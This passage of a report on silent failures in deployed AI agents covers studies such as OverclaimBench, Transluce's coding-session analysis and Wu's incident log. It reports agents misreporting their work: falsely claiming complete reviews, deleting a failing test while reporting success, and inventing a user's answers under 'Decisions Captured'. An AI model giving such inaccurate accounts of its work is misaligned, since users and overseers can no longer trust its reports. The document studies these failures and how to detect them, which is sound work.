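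Averaging across servers can hide such a fault. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of test questions wrong, and a fault raises this to 30% on servers that handle 0.8% of requests. On 10,000 questions spread across all the servers, the fault adds about 16 errors to the usual 1,000, fewer than the 30 or so by which the total typically varies by chance. If an engineer instead sends 100 questions to each server, a healthy server will get about 10 wrong and an affected one about 30. Companies test chips one at a time for the same reason.

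### What could carry over to language models

Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, which is close to what Ripple does for processors. The online shop could do the same by mixing test orders with known answers into its agent's work and sending any refunds to a draft of the database. If the agent starts getting the test orders wrong, something has changed, even if every answer looks reasonable.

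The test orders should resemble the real ones. Stress tests missed most of ByteDance's defective GPUs because the tests lacked the data that triggered the errors. A benchmark of general knowledge can similarly miss a model's mistakes about duplicate charges. The shop could save every order its agent mishandled and replay it whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

Language models also have to be tested for as long as they are in use. Chips need this because they wear out. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, but the serving software, the tools an agent uses and the questions people ask all change.

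Operators can also remove a suspect component before they understand what is wrong with it. ByteDance drops a whole group of machines, and large companies retire an entire processor, although Wang and colleagues found that about half of the faulty processors had only one defective core. An operator of a language model could likewise take a server out of service, return to an earlier version of the model or send one kind of order to an employee until someone has found the cause.

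Comparison with a working copy can identify a defective chip, but the method does not carry over to language models. About one chip in 1,000 silently corrupts data, so when two chips disagree, a third will almost always show which one is defective. Copies of a language model share the same learned errors, so none of them can serve as the working copy, and a different model has learned errors of its own.

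## Comparisons of what agents report with what they did

Engineers can check a chip against a working copy. Agents have no such copy, but they leave a record of their work. An investigator can compare an agent's final report with that record and count the silent errors that the user never noticed.

The software around an agent usually logs every tool call and its result, so the agent's report can be compared with that log and with the final state of the files and databases it worked on. Suppose the shop's agent reports that it read 20 customers' order histories and refunded 14 of them. The log may show that it opened only 12 histories, and the database may contain only 13 refunds. Neither comparison would reveal the mistaken refund for the second lamp, because the report matches both records.

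### File reviews with files left out

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench to test whether agents accurately describe the extent of their work. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs: a security audit, a review of server configurations, a decision on whether a payments program was ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on a software team's backlog. Each job involved at least 100 files, but all the text fitted in the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompts did not pressure the agents, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

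A program then searched each log for lines that appear in only one file, and counted a file as opened if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent. If any files were unopened, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of those files and judged whether the agent had admitted not opening them, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

| Per 100 runs | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
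|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 | 80% |

Of the 1,140 runs, 774 left at least one file unopened, and 622 of those ended in a misleading report, so the detection rate was about 20%. The chance that the agent had skipped a file was 68% across all runs and 63% (622 of 988) when the report mentioned no gap. A report that mentioned no gap was therefore very weak evidence of a complete review.

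These figures favor the agents, because a file counted as opened if the agent read even one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

### What the agents missed

Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a program that stored full payment-card numbers or a backup job that reported success while failing. The researchers had recorded in advance which lines an agent had to read to find each defect. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the necessary lines and 1.8% when they had not.

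| Kind of review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. This ratio pools jobs of different difficulty, so skipped files may not explain the whole difference. Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of defects, but their users had a reason to look further. Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, so even a true claim of having opened every file is only modest reassurance.

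In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to hand parts of the job to subagents, which the main agent starts and directs, or to do all the work themselves, with 600 runs in each condition. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. Among the incomplete reviews, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so delegation left users with fewer silent gaps. But admissions fell proportionally more, from 66 to 12, so the detection rate got worse and the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%.

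The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The results are strong evidence about long, tedious reviews, but they don't establish how often the behavior occurs in agents' work generally.

### Misreported success in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) looked for similar behavior in ordinary use. Transluce, a research organization, analyzed about 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and the rest from its own staff. It used Claude Opus 5 to check each session for "overselling", meaning claims that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the log supports. It then had a second model argue against every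 case the first rated severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

Agents oversold their work in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, and 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case. The rates for Transluce's own sessions were 5.7% and 0.1%.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software plan and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. Each time, the agent made up a choice for the user. It saved the choices in a file that other agents would treat as final and presented them under the heading "Decisions Captured". The user then asked where the answers had come from. The tool's replies had the usual form but no content, much like the plausible wrong values that experimenters plant in tool results.

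A milder case involved a new link on a web page behind a login. The agent couldn't see the page but listed the link under "Verified working". Transluce did not rate this as severe, because the user could check the link at a glance.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines SWE-chat cases in which the agent later admitted that its report had been wrong, most often because it had overstated its success. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded time. These averages leave out any harm done by errors that never came to light.

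### Why one study found 80% and the other 2%

Most of the difference comes from what the two studies counted.

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| OverclaimBench: misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench: misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 54.6% |
| OverclaimBench: false claims of a complete review, as a share of all reviews | 35.9% |
| Transluce: any overselling, as a share of SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
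| Transluce: severe overselling, as a share of SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The 80% figure covers only reviews in which the agent did not open every file, and it includes reports that merely failed to mention this. Transluce found omissions hard to detect, since proving that an agent never did something requires checking the whole session, and it decided not to measure laziness. OverclaimBench avoids this difficulty because the researchers know which files the agent was supposed to open.

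The standard for severity causes the largest drop. Only about one in 19 oversold sessions met it, partly because Transluce treated unclear cases as not severe. A session in which a reviewer skips ten files without reporting it would often not count as severe, even if one of the files contained a serious defect.

The close match between 35.9% and 34.7% is probably a coincidence. The tasks were very different, and more than three-quarters of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the Claude models in OverclaimBench. Transluce also judged each session at its worst point, so a false claim counted even if the agent corrected it a few messages later. Some of these errors were therefore silent only briefly. The much lower rate among Transluce's own staff is another reason not to treat any of these figures as typical of agents.

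### Whether the models know that their reports mislead

OverclaimBench counts a report as an overclaim if it conflicts with evidence the agent had, regardless of intent. The evidence was in the model's context, as tool calls. In a fifth of incomplete reviews the model admitted the gap, which shows that models can use this evidence.

A skipped file leaves no entry in the log. To notice it, the agent has to compare the list of files with everything it has opened. This is trivial for a program, but a model can easily omit it while writing a summary. When subagents do the work, the main agent may have only their summaries. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

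A small follow-up suggests that some false reports come from a mistaken impression of the work. The researchers gave a model one flawed proof and asked the model to approve it. When the model did, it restated the bad step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the bad step was the only one without any. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page, in which case it had no doubt to disclose.

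Transluce's sessions include clearer cases. In one, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user, with a check mark, that the integration tests had been converted. The note rules out simple ignorance as the reason for the omission, but it does not establish a plan to deceive.

Training may reward such omissions if the grader sees only the final report. OpenAI explained false claims by its earlier model o3 in a similar way, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 205 of their 219 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training did not solve the problem for long reviews, though the number might have been higher without it, and long reviews are tedious rather than impossible.

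In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to the company's Codex agent substantially reduced these omissions. In Kraishan's work, by contrast, an extra instruction to check tool results made almost no difference. One possible reason is that an agent blocked by a missing file has usually already received an error message and only has to report it, whereas Kraishan's agents first had to notice that something was wrong.

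### Grading the database instead of the report

Checking an agent's report against a log can confirm that the agent did what it said, but may not show whether the result is right. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which tests agents in an isolated copy of a business's systems. After an agent finishes, a program inspects the final state of the database and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. The agent may take any valid route to the correct final state.

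The benchmark has 507 workflows from settings such as shops, hotels, car insurance and IT support. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, reports that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the database. For example, an agent might refund the right customer the right amount but fail to cancel the second delivery. Each tool call would succeed, so a monitor that checked only for error messages or invalid calls would miss the failure.

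The models' results also varied from one attempt to the next. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts but completed 47.5% of workflows in all 20 attempts. If every attempt at every workflow had the same independent chance of success, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Opus 5 therefore seems to complete nearly half of the workflows very reliably and to succeed on average in roughly 36% of attempts at the rest. For the open-weight model Kimi-K3, the two rates were 57.4% and 17.6%, which implies an average of about 48% on the workflows it did not complete every time.

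When results vary like this, running the job twice in separate drafts and comparing the drafts could expose many failures. But the comparison would miss an error if both attempts left the database in the same wrong state, and the success rates don't measure how often that happens.

ThinkingBox can detect a wrong end state because its designers wrote a check for each workflow in advance. A business rarely has such a check for a new request. The success rates measure how often a user who assumed the work was done would be right. They don't measure honesty, since an agent can fail a workflow and admit it.

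### Eight weeks of failures in one assistant

Benchmarks give every agent a clear beginning and end, but an agent that runs for months can fail between tasks. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that had been running on a single Mac since March 2026. It ran about 40 scheduled jobs, some using language models to turn notes and articles into digests, and sent messages by WhatsApp and Discord. Over eight weeks in the spring, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated indicators looked normal, and sorted them into five classes.

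| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1, plus six smaller events | A text-processing tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character and shut down a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without it for five days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A service had used up its quota, but the alert gave only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
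| Fabrication by a language model | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news item |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days while tools without permission to inspect the disk returned empty results, which looked normal |

Four of these classes would be familiar to anyone who maintains ordinary software. Fabrication is the new one, and Wu calls it "fail-plausible". The false news item came about in six steps:

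1. An article that the system had collected contained a malformed character.
2. The character interrupted a program that was writing a request to a language model, so the request arrived incomplete.
3. The receiving program rejected it with an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function wrote the message to the same output stream as the data, and the next program saved it as if it were a summary of the article.
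5. Another model call, which was supposed to find themes across the day's summaries, received a collection of error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The third step reported an error, and the fourth made it silent. Facebook's database rows went missing in a similar way, because the next program accepted a file size of zero as valid input. A language model is even more vulnerable to this because it accepts any text as input. A conventional program that expected a date and a title in each summary could have rejected the error messages.

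### What the human reader caught

A person reading the system's messages discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures. The clues included a digest that seemed shallow, a message split in two, and a report that never arrived. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, and nearly all of them kept passing during most of the incidents.

Wu concludes that the human reader was the best detector. That is true of these incidents, but the comparison favors the reader because Wu included only failures with a silent phase, which excludes any that the tests caught immediately. So the incidents are evidence only that a person found most of the failures that the automated checks had already missed. This person was also the system's developer and set aside half an hour a week to look for problems, so most users would probably notice less.

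For months, 67 of the automated checks tested nothing because they ran an empty piece of code, which always passes. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking part of the system to test a new check, which raised no alarm. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, but the checks added afterward would have at least partly blocked 13 from recurring.

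The record covers one system, one operator and eight weeks, so its percentages are not estimates for agents in general. It also omits failures that nobody had noticed by the end of that period. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also drafted the paper, and no independent reviewer checked the classification. The individual histories are more useful than the totals, because one well-documented case is enough to show that an error message can become a false news item.

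### Completion as a state that a program can inspect

An agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it has, so the surrounding software should check whatever it can. In a file review, a program could compare the log with the list of assigned files and add the names of any unopened files to the report. OverclaimBench already makes this comparison to grade agents. The shop could take the number of refunds from the database instead of the agent's summary.

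If the program counts a file as reviewed once the agent has opened it, the agent can pass by printing one line from each file. It would be better to require a short finding for every file, with the lines that support it, although someone would still have to judge whether the findings were right.

OverclaimBench and ThinkingBox have tested logs and end states as ways to measure failures, but neither tested whether attaching the results to an agent's report helps users make fewer mistakes. Wu's system offers some experience with a live check. One finished job had never run because nobody had scheduled it, so Wu wrote a program to compare the jobs that should exist with those on the schedule. For a time the program also corrected the differences it found, but a bug made it repeatedly create duplicate entries. Wu then restricted the program to observing.

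### Runs that stop before they finish

A run that stops early needs a status that nobody can mistake for success. Ordinary software should set this status where possible, because the model may leave the problem out of its summary. The software must also set it correctly. One weekly job in Wu's system always recorded that its language model had worked, even when the call had failed, and filled the empty report with leftover headings. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

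A job that never starts can't record anything, so another program has to detect that no recent result exists. Fail-stop processors need time limits for the same reason. Wu added such a check after the monitoring script had been down for seven days. The script now regularly updates a small file, and a separate job checks the file's age.

OpenAI has tested two approaches that depend on the model's cooperation, the instructions in Codex and training models to write separate confessions. Software can set the status without the model's cooperation, but none of these studies compared that approach with instructions or training.

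### Error messages that a model might retell

An agent that calls a tool needs to see the error message if the call fails, and Kraishan's agents usually treated such messages as problems. A model that only summarizes the results doesn't need the message and may work it into the summary as if it were a result. The program that connects the agent to the summarizing model should therefore pass on valid data or stop the job, and send error messages separately to someone who can act on them.

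Wu fixed the false news item mainly by adding one redirection operator, which sent diagnostic messages to a separate output stream. Alerts also had to be kept separate. The system had saved one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message, and when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing a security setting on the Mac. The software now labels alerts and removes them before passing the conversation to the model.

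The only evidence for these repairs is a before-and-after comparison. Wu reports that no problem has recurred if a program now scans the whole system for it, as one does for misdirected diagnostic messages, but the follow-up lasted weeks at most. In one summarizing job, the kinds of unsupported claim that Wu had targeted fell by 53% to 92%. Those reductions followed several changes, including stricter prompts and labels for the strength of evidence, so they don't isolate the effect of keeping error messages out. A fault-injection experiment could isolate it by planting the same errors in two copies of a system, one with separate channels and one without, and counting how many each copy presents to the user as news.
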